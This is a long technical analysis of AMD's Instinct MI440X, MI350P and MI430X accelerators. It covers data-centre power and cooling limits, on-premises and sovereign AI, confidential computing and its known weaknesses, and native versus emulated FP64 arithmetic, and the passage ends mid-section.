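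| Eight accelerators of | Accelerators alone | Whole server | Servers in an 8 kW rack | In a 15 kW rack | In a 30 kW rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 W (card, reduced mode) | 3.6 kW | 7.6 kW | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 600 W (card) | 4.8 kW | 8.8 kW | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 W (air-cooled module) | 8.0 kW | 12.0 kW | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,400 W (liquid-cooled module) | 11.2 kW | 15.2 kW | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A room designed for ordinary business software typically allows 5 to 10 kW per rack, and a newer or upgraded one may allow 15 kW. A 30 kW rack is near the upper end of what most operators will cool with air alone, and they usually need doors or panels to separate the hot and cold air at that level.

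The wiring sets the first limit. A common circuit for an American server rack supplies 30 amps of three-phase power at 208 volts. Electrical rules allow a continuous load of 80% of that, or 8.6 kW, which is enough for eight cards at 450 watts but slightly too little for eight at 600. This helps explain why AMD included the reduced mode. Eight 1,000-watt modules would need a 60-amp circuit, which can carry 17.3 kW. In Europe, a 16-amp circuit at 400 volts carries about 11 kW and a 32-amp circuit about 22 kW. Important servers have two power feeds, and each must carry the full load if the other fails, so the electrician has to upgrade both.

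Airflow sets the second limit. Air typically warms by about 15 °C as it passes through a server, and a cubic metre of it absorbs roughly 1.2 kilojoules per degree. The 12 kW server therefore needs two-thirds of a cubic metre of cold air every second. In rooms that supply cold air through the floor, an ordinary perforated floor tile delivers perhaps 0.15 to 0.25 cubic metres per second, so the server would need the output of three or four tiles. If the room supplies less, the server draws in its own exhaust, and the GPUs slow down to avoid overheating.

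These problems are modest compared with those of a rack-scale system. *Advancing AI 2026* (Gergs and Belkhit, 2026), an ABI Research analysis, reports that Schneider Electric and AMD's reference design for installing Helios covers racks of up to 246 kW. Cooling a rack at that limit with air alone would take nearly 14 cubic metres of air per second. Even if liquid removes 89% of the heat, as AMD estimates, the building's air conditioning would have to handle the remaining 27 kW, which is more than two of the 12 kW servers give off.

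Whether AMD could keep its promise therefore depends on the data centre. A company that already runs eight-GPU servers with 1,000-watt accelerators could replace one with an MI440X server without other changes if the new GPU used no more power than the old one. A data centre with 15 kW racks could probably power one server per rack, leaving most of the shelf space empty. An older server room with 8 kW racks would need new circuits and probably more cooling, unless AMD had cut the power to around 450 watts per GPU.

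Reuters described the second and third kinds of building when it wrote, in the version carried by Republic World's *CES 2026* (2026), that the MI440X is meant to fit into infrastructure "not specifically designed for AI clusters". This is the more demanding reading of AMD's claim, and at 1,000 watts per GPU it would be true for only some of those buildings.

### Which chip it was

An MI455X at full power could not have gone into such a server. The rack's 246 kW divided among 72 GPUs is 3.4 kW each, including each GPU's share of the CPUs, switches and other equipment. Eight GPUs at that rate would use 27 kW. An eight-GPU server would use less because it doesn't need the rack's switches or retimers, but AMD would still have had to cut the chip's power substantially.

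ServeTheHome presumed that AMD was doing this when it called the MI440X a scaled-back MI455X. Much of the MI455X's input and output hardware would also be unnecessary in an eight-GPU server. Its 36 scale-up links connect it to the rack's twelve switches, whereas each GPU in AMD's earlier eight-GPU servers uses seven links, one to each of the other GPUs.

AMD's statement that the MI440X "builds on" the MI430X suggests that it uses that chip's compute chiplets rather than the MI455X's. The difference matters to buyers because the MI455X peaks at 40 PFLOPS in FP4, while AMD lists the MI430X, whose compute chiplets give their area to double precision, at 9.2. For a server with eight GPUs, the totals are 320 and 74 PFLOPS. The older MI350X also peaks at 9.2 PFLOPS, so if AMD had used the MI430X's compute chiplets, the new server would have had no more FP4 throughput than the one it replaced.

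For a company with few users, this might not have mattered much. The MI430X and the MI455X have the same memory bandwidth, 23.3 TB/s, nearly three times the MI350X's 8 TB/s. Suppose a server runs a model in which every token uses every parameter, stored in FP4. An MI455X has to serve about 430 users with each pass through the model before arithmetic limits its speed more than memory does. The MI430X, with its lower peak arithmetic speed, reaches that point at about 100. Below 100 users, memory would limit both chips, and they would produce text equally fast.

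A company's internal chatbot could easily stay below that number. So although it is still more natural to read the MI440X, an AI server part, as a low-precision chip, AMD could also have sold an MI430X derivative to the customers it described. They would have noticed a large improvement in some of their work, but much less in training and in processing large batches of documents.

AMD's phrase "builds on" can also be read more loosely. The MI430X and the MI440X were the two products in the family not used in Helios, and the phrase may refer to a shared server board, or only to the order of the announcements.

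On 3 February 2026, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked Su whether AMD would sell eight-GPU servers based on the MI455's architecture. She answered that the "MI450 series" has several variants, including an eight-GPU form, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). AMD was then using "MI450" for the whole family, so her answer fits either account.

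### The MI350P, a card for the same buyers

On 7 May 2026 AMD launched the MI350P, a PCIe card with the previous generation's architecture, for companies that want to run AI in their existing data centres. AMD (2026) presented it as an alternative to the cloud and to large GPU platforms, which it warned can require "expensive redesigns in data center power and cooling". AMD did not mention the MI440X there, but an eight-GPU server is the sort of platform the warning covers.

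AMD had not put a current Instinct chip on a card since the MI210 in early 2022, according to StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI350P*. Every generation in between came as modules on a common eight-GPU board, which needs a special chassis. StorageReview thinks this suits the largest operators but does not work for companies that cannot commit to a custom AI rack. If so, the MI440X would have the same drawback, because Su also described it as an eight-GPU server.

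The MI350P is half of an MI350X. AMD put four compute chiplets on one base chiplet, where the larger product has eight on two.

| | MI350P card | MI350X module |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 600 W, or 450 W | 1,000 W |
| Memory | 144 GB of HBM3E | 288 GB of HBM3E |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Peak FP4 | 4.6 PFLOPS | 9.2 PFLOPS |
| Peak FP8 | 2.3 PFLOPS | 4.6 PFLOPS |
| Scale-up links | None | Direct links to seven other GPUs |

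Two cards thus match the peak throughput of one module but use 1,200 watts, 20% more. The buyer pays for the convenience in electricity.

AMD also published estimates of the card's real-world performance, which chip companies seldom do. It expects 2,299 TFLOPS in FP4, half the peak, and 1,529 in FP8, two-thirds of the peak. StorageReview attributes the gap to the 600-watt limit and to memory bandwidth. The PCIe standard allows no more than 600 watts, so AMD could not have given the card more power. AMD expects the card to be only 1.5 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, although its peak rate doubles.

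The card suits models that fit on one GPU. A model with 70 billion eight-bit parameters takes 70 GB and leaves about the same amount for users' conversations. At the 3.6 TB/s that AMD expects in practice, the card can read the whole model in 19 milliseconds, so each user could get at most about 50 tokens per second. Eight cards can run eight copies of the model without exchanging data. An operator can also divide one card into four parts with 36 GB each and run a separate small model on each part.

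Larger models have to be split across cards. Eight cards have 1,152 GB of memory in total, enough for a trillion four-bit parameters. They have no scale-up links, so all traffic between them goes through the PCIe slots at 128 GB/s per card, or 64 GB/s in each direction. StorageReview considers this workable for inference but recommends the module version for training that depends heavily on communication.

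Fine-tuning shows the difference. Suppose a company retrains all the parameters of a 30-billion-parameter model and processes 100,000 tokens per step. At about 16 bytes per parameter, the model and the data structures used to train it need 480 GB, so they fit in memory. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or 18,000 trillion operations per step. AMD expects each MI350P to deliver 713 TFLOPS in BF16, so eight of them would need 3.2 seconds per step.

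After each step the cards have to combine their gradients, the corrections each has calculated for the parameters. The gradients take up 60 GB at two bytes each. The cards usually combine them by passing data around a ring, which requires each card to send 105 GB. That takes 1.6 seconds over PCIe and makes a step 50% longer, unless software can send some of the data while the arithmetic is still running. An MI355X could send the same data in 0.2 seconds if the software used all seven of its scale-up links.

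AMD recommends the MI350P mostly for inference and for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using a company's documents. It had promised that the MI440X would also handle training and fine-tuning. The MI350P therefore covers the part of the MI440X's market that ordinary buildings can most easily accommodate, but it is of little use to companies that want to train models.

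#### Servers and prices

Server makers adopted the card quickly. Dell announced support in two air-cooled PowerEdge servers from July 2026. ServeTheHome saw it in machines from Gigabyte, Inventec, MiTAC and ASUS at the Computex trade show in Taipei, and soon afterwards in an HPE server that companies also buy for general computing. Supermicro fits up to ten cards into one air-cooled chassis. ServeTheHome could not get a card to test and was told this was because of customer demand. It attributed the interest to the many companies that can't run racks of 100 kW or more but know how to run PCIe cards.

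In a footnote to *AAI 2026* (2026), the release for its July event, AMD estimates that a server with MI350P cards costs $327,238. The test system had eight cards, which works out at about $41,000 per card, including a share of the rest of the server.

AMD used this estimate to claim that the card produces up to 4.2 times as many tokens per second per dollar as the competition. The test ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, first with one request at a time and then in eight more rounds with up to 512 at once. The 4.2 figure is the best ratio from any round, not an average. The footnote names Nvidia's H200 NVL as the competitor, but the only Nvidia price it gives is for a server with a different card, the RTX PRO 6000, so it is unclear what AMD compared the card with. AMD used an internal estimate for the price of its own server and a list price from a manufacturer's website for the Nvidia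 server. A buyer could check the claim more reliably with price quotations for both servers and a test on its own model.

### Nvidia's eight-GPU server

Nvidia's closest equivalent to the MI440X is the HGX Rubin NVL8, a board that connects eight Rubin GPUs for use in servers with x86 CPUs from AMD or Intel. Each GPU has 288 GB of memory, for a total of 2.3 TB. The GPUs communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up technology, at 3.6 TB/s each, the same speed as in the 72-GPU rack. A company can therefore buy Rubin without buying a whole rack or switching to Nvidia's CPUs.

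Nvidia's product suits a smaller buyer's scale, but it needs liquid cooling. A company with an air-cooled data centre has to choose an older eight-GPU server or PCIe cards such as the H200 NVL and the RTX PRO 6000, which are in the same power range as the MI350P.

Nvidia also has no flagship-class card to compete with the MI350P, according to StorageReview. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia never released the "B300 NVL", a Blackwell card with high-bandwidth memory, although Inventec still showed it as a server option at Computex. The H200 NVL has one advantage for larger models, since up to four cards can exchange data directly over NVLink, while the MI350P has no such connection.

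An air-cooled MI440X server would have put eight closely linked GPUs of the newest generation in buildings without liquid cooling, which neither company's current products do. It's impossible to say whether AMD could have built one with competitive performance. At 1,000 watts, each GPU would have had less than a third of the power that the Helios reference design allows per GPU.

### The MI440X after CES

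AMD continued to promote the MI440X for about a month. AMD (2026) listed the announcement among the highlights of its fourth-quarter 2025 results, and Su again described a compact eight-GPU server on the earnings call that day. But she told the analyst from Morgan Stanley that the "vast majority" of the family's business in 2026 would be rack-scale systems.

On the next call, on 5 May, Su no longer mentioned the MI440X in her prepared remarks (AMD, 2026). She talked at length about Helios and said that leading customers' forecasts for the MI450 series had exceeded AMD's original plans. The MI350P came out two days later.

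At the July launch, AMD (2026) introduced the MI400 series as a family of two, the MI455X and the MI430X, leaving out the MI440X. It credited the MI350P with "bringing seamless AI acceleration to existing infrastructure", similar words to those it had used in January for the MI440X, which "integrates seamlessly into existing infrastructure". Gergs and Belkhit, who attended the event, also describe a line-up of two products for two groups of customers.

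In November AMD expanded the family with the MI450X, which Peddie describes as another GPU for Helios. Late that month, AMD's product page for the series still listed the MI455X and MI430X but not the MI440X. However, the MI430X page, which AMD had updated with the specifications from the July launch, included a picture labelled as the die of the "MI430X, MI440X, MI455X". The label suggests that the three products share a layout, but it may be left over from January.

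Server makers have not supplied the missing details about the MI440X. In Supermicro's *Learn What’s Coming in the Next Wave of AI* (2026), the new AMD systems are a version of Helios and PCIe servers with the MI350P. Dell recommends the XE9785 with the MI355X for its customers' most demanding work. StorageReview's *AMD Instinct Coder Puts 8 MI325X GPUs Behind Local AI Coding* describes a product for companies that want AI coding tools on their own premises. It uses the MI325X, from 2024, and serves up to 50 developers, 30 of them at the same time. This is close to the use AMD intended for the MI440X, so older eight-GPU servers can do at least some of that work.

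AMD does not appear to have explained the omission, and no server with the MI440X seems to be on sale. AMD may have postponed it, abandoned it or reserved it for particular customers. A shortage of parts is one plausible reason. If the MI440X used the same 2-nanometre chiplets and HBM4 as the other MI400 accelerators, each one would have used parts that AMD could have put into Helios racks, for which demand already exceeded its plans. The MI350P uses older HBM3E memory, so it would not have used any of the HBM4 supply.

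Su's answer in February applied only to 2026, so it did not rule out an eight-GPU product later. But AMD plans to release the next generation, the MI500 series, in 2027, and a delayed MI440X would then have to compete with it for the attention of customers and server makers.

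## Keeping data in-house, and what sovereign AI adds

Companies that buy an eight-GPU server or a box of MI350P cards can "keep data inside their own facilities", as King wrote of the MI440X. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Some data must not leave an organisation's control.
2. Using a cloud service takes the data out of that control.
3. Processing the data on the organisation's own hardware keeps it there.

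"Control" can refer to where the data is stored, who can read it during processing, or which country's law applies to the company that runs the computer. A German hospital that rents servers in Frankfurt from an American provider keeps its patient records in Germany. But the provider's administrators may be able to read the records during processing, and an American court can order the provider to hand them over, because the CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, covers data that a provider controls wherever it is stored.

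### Does the data have to stay in the building?

Both the EU's data protection regulation and HIPAA, the American health privacy law, let a hospital send patient records to an outside company under a suitable contract. *Why do some enterprises need to run AI on-premise?* (2026), a page from the technology podcast Chain of Thought, is stricter than privacy law usually is, stating that in regulated industries such data can't leave the building.

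AMD doesn't treat in-house processing as an absolute requirement either. Its *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026) suggests that government agencies could use AMD's security features to help them train and run models on health records, tax data and intelligence material, and it lists suitable cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. A hospital that insists on local processing is therefore more likely to be following its own policy, a contract or an unusually strict national rule.

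A bank may have a stronger case for keeping some of its data in-house. Plans for a client's takeover bid are not personal data, so privacy law does little to protect them, but a leak could ruin the deal.

How much control a customer gives up depends on the kind of cloud service. Daftari (2026) warns in *The push for AI sovereignty* that employees may paste customer proposals or internal reports into public AI tools without knowing how the tool's owner stores them. The bank could avoid this by renting GPUs and running its own model on them. But its data could still be exposed during processing, because encryption normally protects data only in storage and on the network, and a processor has to decrypt data to work on it. Cloud servers run customers' virtual machines under a program called a hypervisor, and whoever controls the hypervisor can ordinarily read the virtual machines' memory.

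### What local hardware leaves open

A server in the hospital's basement keeps the records on site, as long as the backups stay there too. It also prevents the cloud provider's administrators from reading them, but several other risks remain.

Insiders are one such risk. Suppose the hospital installs an assistant that answers questions from the hospital's documents and gives it a single account with access to everything. A receptionist could then learn about a colleague's illness by asking the assistant, even though the hospital's record system would have blocked access to the file. To prevent this, the assistant has to check the user's permissions for every document it retrieves.

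Remote administration is another. Most servers contain a small management computer that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its software over the network, even when the main processor is off. Equipment suppliers may also ask for remote access for maintenance. An attacker who gets into either has almost as much power as someone standing in the server room.

The hospital also has to install security fixes for the operating system, the GPU software and the firmware (the low-level code inside the chips). A large cloud provider has specialists for this, and a small hospital may take longer to install them.

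Data can also leave through the AI application. Some products run a small model locally and forward difficult questions to a larger one in the cloud. An assistant that searches the web may put a patient's age, town and rare diagnosis into the search query. Local hardware keeps data in-house only if somebody checks every outside service the software calls.

Daftari cites IBM's 2026 report on data breaches, in which more than 20% of organisations reported breaches aimed at AI models or applications. As Daftari reports it, the figure doesn't separate local from cloud systems, so it shows that AI systems are targets but not that moving them in-house makes them safer.

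### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is the main alternative for an organisation that wants to use someone else's hardware without letting the operator read its data. An industry consortium defines it as protecting data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment" (*Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, 2025). A trusted execution environment is an area that the machine's other software, including the hypervisor, cannot read or alter. Attestation is signed evidence of which hardware and software are in that area.

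AMD's server CPUs already offer this for virtual machines, under the name SEV-SNP. AMD (2023) described how to extend the protection to devices such as GPUs, and AMD lists the matching features in its white paper on the MI455X. If the hospital rented a virtual machine with four MI455Xs, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Each GPU starts from a hardware root of trust, which is built into the silicon and prevents the chip from running untrusted firmware.
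2. The CPU starts the virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets. A separate security processor records a digital fingerprint of the software that the machine loads.
3. The security processor tells each GPU to lock its settings. The virtual machine checks the GPU's certificates, which lead back to the manufacturer, and a report on its firmware. Any attempt to change a protected setting now either fails or puts the GPU into an error state.
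4. If the virtual machine accepts the GPUs, they can read and write its private memory directly, over an encrypted link.
5. The hospital requests a signed attestation report on the virtual machine. If the fingerprint matches the one it expects, the hospital sends the key that decrypts the patient records.
6. The model runs. The MI455X can encrypt the traffic between GPUs with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects tampering, so the protected area covers all four GPUs.
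7. When the job ends, the GPUs must erase the hospital's data before the operator can assign them to another customer.

GPUs without this support are untrusted, so the virtual machine has to pass data to them through a shared buffer that the operator's software can see. That data needs a separate encryption scheme, and the extra copying takes time.

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, points out in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the program that starts the virtual machine is not secret. The processor needs it unencrypted to begin running it. A bank that also wants to hide its own software can start with a small program that contains nothing secret and fetches the rest from encrypted storage.

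AMD said in its July launch announcement that the whole MI400 series has secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs, so the MI430X should have them too. But AMD describes the encryption between GPUs as optional, and it notes that server makers or cloud providers have to switch on its CPUs' security features. Customers should therefore ask which protections are active before sending any data.

### The trust that remains

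Confidential computing reduces the number of parties the hospital has to trust, but it still has to trust the chip maker. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, users trust AMD to have put no back door in the silicon, to keep its root keys safe and to write security firmware without exploitable flaws. The primer adds that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. If a bug in the hospital's own application leaks records, the attestation report will still look normal.

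Customers have to trust the lowest layers of firmware, which are closed-source and can't be inspected. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) argues that this trust is limited because every user of the hardware gets the same firmware. A cloud operator therefore cannot prepare a special version for one victim, and customers can refuse to use machines that run an outdated version.

This protects well against a dishonest cloud operator, but less well against a dishonest manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that the design cannot stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid attestations for a fake environment. The hospital might then send its key to the agency. The forgery would not necessarily let the agency read data on a genuine machine that was already running.

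The hospital also has to trust whoever houses the machine. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a cloud company that misuses its software, but not one that physically attacks its own hardware. In October 2025 researchers compromised encrypted data by placing a device on the connection between a server and its DDR5 memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. The MI455X's own memory sits inside the chip package, where it should be much harder to tap, but the CPU next to it uses DDR5. A hospital that keeps the server in its own locked room is less exposed to this kind of attack.

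Researchers also keep finding flaws that don't require tampering with the memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports two from November. In the Mior attack, a team at ETH Zurich interfered with the CPU's security set-up while the server was starting. The team could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, and it succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. It also made a malicious virtual machine produce the attestation report of a harmless one, which defeats the check the hospital relies on before releasing its key.

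An attacker needs control of both the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware to do this. A cloud operator has both, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers even from the operator. The team tested one current EPYC model rather than the "Venice" CPUs in Helios, so it hasn't shown that MI455X systems are vulnerable. AMD has issued fixes for the processor but planned to give server makers the rest of the Mior fix only in December.

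*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, from the same line of research, describes a wider problem in the design. All of SEV-SNP's guarantees depend on AMD's security processor, which relies on the connections inside the chip to deliver its messages correctly. But software that SEV-SNP treats as untrusted can reconfigure those connections.

A customer's data can also go to the wrong machine after the customer has checked the right one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of combining the two, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised server.

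For a bank that mainly worries about a rogue administrator at its cloud provider, confidential computing is still a large improvement, because the attacks are difficult and AMD can fix many of the flaws. It helps much less against the risk of a foreign government pressuring the chip maker. Buying the same chips for a local server doesn't remove that risk either.

### What makes AI sovereign

The state or public institutions that control a sovereign AI system decide who may use the machines and for what, and can keep them running if relations with another country deteriorate. Daftari uses "AI sovereignty" in a corporate sense, to mean any organisation's control over its own AI systems, data and models.

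Sovereign AI doesn't have to be on-premises. Zuhair's *AMD Unveils the Instinct MI430X AI Chip For “Leadership Performance”* lists Alice Recoque, a supercomputer planned in France, among the MI430X's first systems. Researchers anywhere in the country could log in to it and use a computer under French and European control without owning any of the hardware. By contrast, a bank in Frankfurt that owns an AMD server has the machine on its premises but depends on an American company for firmware and replacement chips, and on the US government to allow their export.

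The table compares four ways in which a German hospital could process its records.

| Arrangement | Where the records are | Who could read them during processing | Whose law reaches the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| American provider's cloud in Frankfurt | Germany | The provider's administrators | German, EU and US |
| The same cloud with confidential computing | Germany | Nobody at the provider, if the protection holds | German, EU and US |
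| German public supercomputer | Germany | The computing centre's administrators | German and EU |
| The hospital's own server | The hospital | Its own administrators, and suppliers with remote access | German and EU |

With confidential computing, an American court could still order the provider to hand over what it has, but the provider would have only encrypted records.

The last column covers only the operator. Techzine's *Europe's sovereign cloud has a blind spot* also covers the processor maker. It describes a layer of the processor that stays connected to the network and runs beneath the operating system, which cannot see or block it. Goodacre, quoted in the article, argues that a US surveillance law, RISAA, creates a "policy mechanism" for obtaining information from any machine in the world through this layer. The law's future was uncertain in spring 2026, when Congress extended it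 for 45 days to debate reforms. Goodacre's argument is about what the law and the hardware would permit, and is not evidence that AMD or any other chip maker has handed over data this way. An organisation can make such access much harder by disconnecting the server from outside networks, which is easier with its own hardware than with a cloud service.

European critics of confidential computing have similar concerns. *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* (Sardar, 2026), a presentation to an internet standards body, lists trust in chip manufacturers outside Europe as one reason European sovereignty is "broken". SC Media reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, also questions how much the technology helps sovereignty.

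Sovereignty also includes protection against being cut off. Hale (2026), in *Sovereignty is now a question of who can switch access to your*, reports that IT leaders increasingly fear losing access, for geopolitical reasons, to technology they rely on every day. A cloud customer could lose access within minutes. The bank's own server would keep working, but without security fixes and spare parts it would become riskier and less reliable over the years.

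AMD markets the MI430X for sovereign AI and associates that market with "long-term operational control". But AMD (2026) also calls Helios, which uses MI455X chips, a foundation for "hyperscale and sovereign AI". Whether a system is sovereign depends on who owns it, who runs it and under which law, not on which of these chips it uses. AMD's open-source ROCm software helps a little, because a state could study and maintain it without AMD, though it could not do the same with the closed firmware.

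### How many organisations do this, and at what cost

Surveys suggest strong interest in local AI hardware, but much of the evidence comes from companies that stand to profit from it. In a study by Schneider Electric and the research firm Omdia, 55% of enterprises chose on-premises AI infrastructure for sovereignty, privacy and compliance, according to Technical Review Middle East's *On-premises AI infrastructure surges amid sovereignty concerns*. Schneider makes power and cooling equipment for data centres. The 55% is also a share of enterprises, not of computing work, so a firm with one local server and a large cloud bill could count as much as one that runs everything itself.

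Half of UK businesses say that fears about AI make them want more control over their data, according to *Half of UK businesses say AI fears mean they want more control* (Hale, 2026). Wanting more control does not mean they will buy servers, and changing systems may be hard. *The growing importance of AI sovereignty* (Davison, 2026) reports that most organisations surveyed by the research institute of IBM, which sells AI systems and consulting, are locked into AI systems they cannot easily change.

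Cost is another motive. The Datatech Times' *Cloudera survey* (2026) reports that 89% of enterprises had redesigned uses of AI because of their cost. Cloudera, a data-software company, commissioned the poll of 1,500 IT leaders. The result shows that AI bills are a problem, but not that local hardware would reduce them.

That depends heavily on how busy the hardware is. A rough calculation can start from AMD's estimate of $327,238 for a server with eight MI350P cards. If the server lasts four years and uses 13.2 kW including cooling, electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $69,000. The calculation also assumes an administrator who costs $150,000 a year and either spends half their time on a single server or looks after ten servers full-time.

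| Cost per GPU for each hour of use | Busy around the clock | Busy 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| One server | $2.50 | $10.40 |
| Ten servers with one administrator | $1.60 | $6.80 |

Renting is cheaper if a cloud provider charges less per hour for a comparable GPU than the figure in the table. A bank that screens transactions day and night on ten servers has a good chance of saving money with its own hardware. A hospital with one server that doctors use during office hours probably doesn't, unless cloud prices are very high. The calculation leaves out building upgrades, which would make local hardware more expensive.

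Better security could justify paying more. The average data breach costs $4.99 million, according to the IBM report that Daftari cites. If local hardware reduced the hospital's annual chance of a breach by one percentage point, it would save about $50,000 a year on average, or roughly 70 cents per GPU for each hour the server is on. But a hospital without enough staff to maintain the server could just as easily increase its risk.

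## The MI430X: double precision for scientific computing

AMD markets the MI430X for both sovereign AI and science, but only its scientific purpose sets it apart from AMD's other accelerators. AMD projects that the MI430X will peak at 288 TFLOPS in native FP64, compared with 5 TFLOPS for the MI455X and 33 for Nvidia's Rubin.

The MI430X gives a computing centre more double-precision performance but less AI speed. Its FP4 peak of 9.2 PFLOPS is less than a quarter of the MI455X's. Choosing it makes sense only if much of the centre's work needs double precision and the centre can't get that more cheaply another way.

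### How rounding errors accumulate

FP32 keeps about seven significant decimal digits and FP64 about sixteen. Seven digits are enough to record almost any measurement, but may be too few when a program makes a small change many times.

Suppose an ocean model stores a water temperature of 300 kelvin, and sunlight warms the water by 0.00001 kelvin in each time step. Near 300, neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 0.00003 apart. The new temperature, 300.00001, is closer to 300 than to the next available number, so the chip rounds it back to 300. After a million steps the water should be 10 kelvin warmer, but in FP32 it is still at 300.

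If the water warmed by 0.00002 kelvin per step, the chip would instead round up each time, and the water would warm by 30.5 kelvin rather than 20. FP64 numbers near 300 are so close together that the error after a million steps is less than a ten-millionth of a kelvin.

A careful programmer can avoid this failure by storing only the difference from 300, or by keeping track of the rounding errors and adding them back later. AMD warns in a white paper on precision that rounding errors can cascade in FP32, and uses climate models as an example. But according to NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS*, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses FP32 for its daily forecasts. This doesn't refute AMD, because forecasts cover days and climate simulations cover decades, but it shows that the need for FP64 varies even between closely related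 programs.

Some problems are also sensitive to tiny errors in their inputs. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1. If 2.0001 becomes 2.0002, the solution changes to x = 0, y = 2. The condition number measures this sensitivity and is about 40,000 here. As a rule of thumb, a calculation loses four digits of accuracy when the condition number is 10,000 and ten when it is 10 billion. With ten digits lost, an FP64 result would still have about six accurate digits, and an FP32 result would have none.

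### The chip and its four-GPU node

The 288 TFLOPS figure is an engineering projection from July 2026 for a chip due in 2027. Two months earlier, AMD (2026) had projected "more than 200 TFLOPs". According to footnotes on AMD's product page, the figure is for vector arithmetic, which applies the same operation to many separate pairs of numbers. GPUs also have matrix circuits, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once but help only with matrix multiplication. A high vector rate is more useful to scientists because almost any program can use it.

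The FP64 and FP4 peaks are at least consistent with each other. Both would follow from a 2.2 GHz clock if each of the chip's 256 processing units did 512 FP64 operations or 16,384 FP4 operations per cycle.

The MI430X has the same memory as the MI455X, 432 GB with a bandwidth of 23.3 TB/s, but a much simpler network. *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI* (Peddie, 2026) describes AMD's proposed node, which has one EPYC CPU and four GPUs. Each GPU has a direct link to each of the other three, so the node needs no switch. A GPU can send up to 384 GB/s in total, or 128 GB/s to each neighbour. The MI455X can send 1.8 TB/s, almost five times as much.

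Many simulations work well enough with slower links because they divide space into cells, and each cell mostly affects the cells next to it. Suppose each GPU holds a cube of 2,000 × 2,000 × 2,000 cells, with six FP64 values per cell. The cube takes up 384 GB. After each time step, the GPU has to send a neighbouring GPU only the outermost layer of cells on the side they share. Programmers call this a halo exchange. The layer is 192 MB and takes 1.5 milliseconds to send. Reading the whole cube from memory takes at least 16.5 milliseconds, so the links would rarely slow this program down.

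### AMD's argument

AMD's case for a separate scientific chip has three parts:

1. Scientific simulation needs FP64.
2. Emulating FP64 on chips built for AI does not replace native FP64.
3. Supercomputing centres therefore need an accelerator with a large amount of native FP64.

The conclusion also holds only if the programs that need native FP64 would run faster with more of it. Extra FP64 would not speed up a program that spends its time waiting for data from memory.

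AMD criticized emulation at SC26, the annual supercomputing conference, in November 2026. Kampman (2026) reports in *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* that the company considers emulation a poor fit for many scientific workloads.

AMD extends the argument to AI. It expects future models to learn from simulation data, and warns that models trained on numerically unstable data will inherit its flaws. This is a reason to want accurate simulations, but it doesn't favour native circuits, because a simulation using emulated double precision should produce equally good training data if it is equally accurate.

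### How emulation works

The usual method, the Ozaki scheme, splits long numbers into short pieces that AI circuits can multiply quickly.

The same trick works in decimal. Suppose a calculator that can multiply only two-digit numbers must compute 1,234 × 5,678. Splitting the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, gives four short products: 12 × 56 = 672, 12 × 78 = 936, 34 × 56 = 1,904 and 34 × 78 = 2,652. With the right number of zeros added, these become 6,720,000, 93,600, 190,400 and 2,652, which sum to the exact product, 7,006,652.

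A GPU does this for whole matrices:

1. Software finds the largest number in each row of the first matrix and each column of the second. It lines up the other numbers with the largest one, so that digits in the same position have the same place value.
2. It cuts each number into 8-bit pieces. The 53 significant bits of an FP64 number fill seven or eight of them. The first pieces of all the numbers form one matrix, the second pieces form another, and so on.
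3. The GPU multiplies these matrices in pairs on its low-precision circuits. It keeps the running totals in a longer format, so it loses no digits.
4. Software shifts each product to its proper place, adds the products together and converts the result to FP64.

*DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) notes that computation and memory use both grow with the number of pieces. Splitting each number into eight pieces gives 64 pairs of matrices, but software can skip the pairs whose products are too small to matter, leaving 36. With seven pieces, 28 pairs remain. In *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues (2025) went from eight pieces to seven by storing each number's sign only once, which cut computation by 22%.

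A newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders instead of pieces. To multiply 17 by 23, software could divide both by 7, 8 and 9 and keep only the remainders. Dividing by 7 leaves 3 and 2, whose product is 6. The same procedure gives 7 for division by 8, and 4 for division by 9. The only number below 504 (7 × 8 × 9) that leaves the remainders 6, 7 and 4 is 391, the right answer. Each divisor needs one multiplication, so the work grows more slowly than in the original scheme. Full FP64 accuracy takes 15 or 16 divisors with 8-bit integers.

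#### The problem of range

FP64 can store 1,000,000 and 0.000001234 with equal relative precision because each number has its own exponent, which sets the position of the decimal point. The Ozaki scheme loses this flexibility when it lines the numbers up. If both numbers are in the same row, the smaller one's digits start twelve places further to the right. With a fixed number of pieces, some or all of those digits may be cut off.

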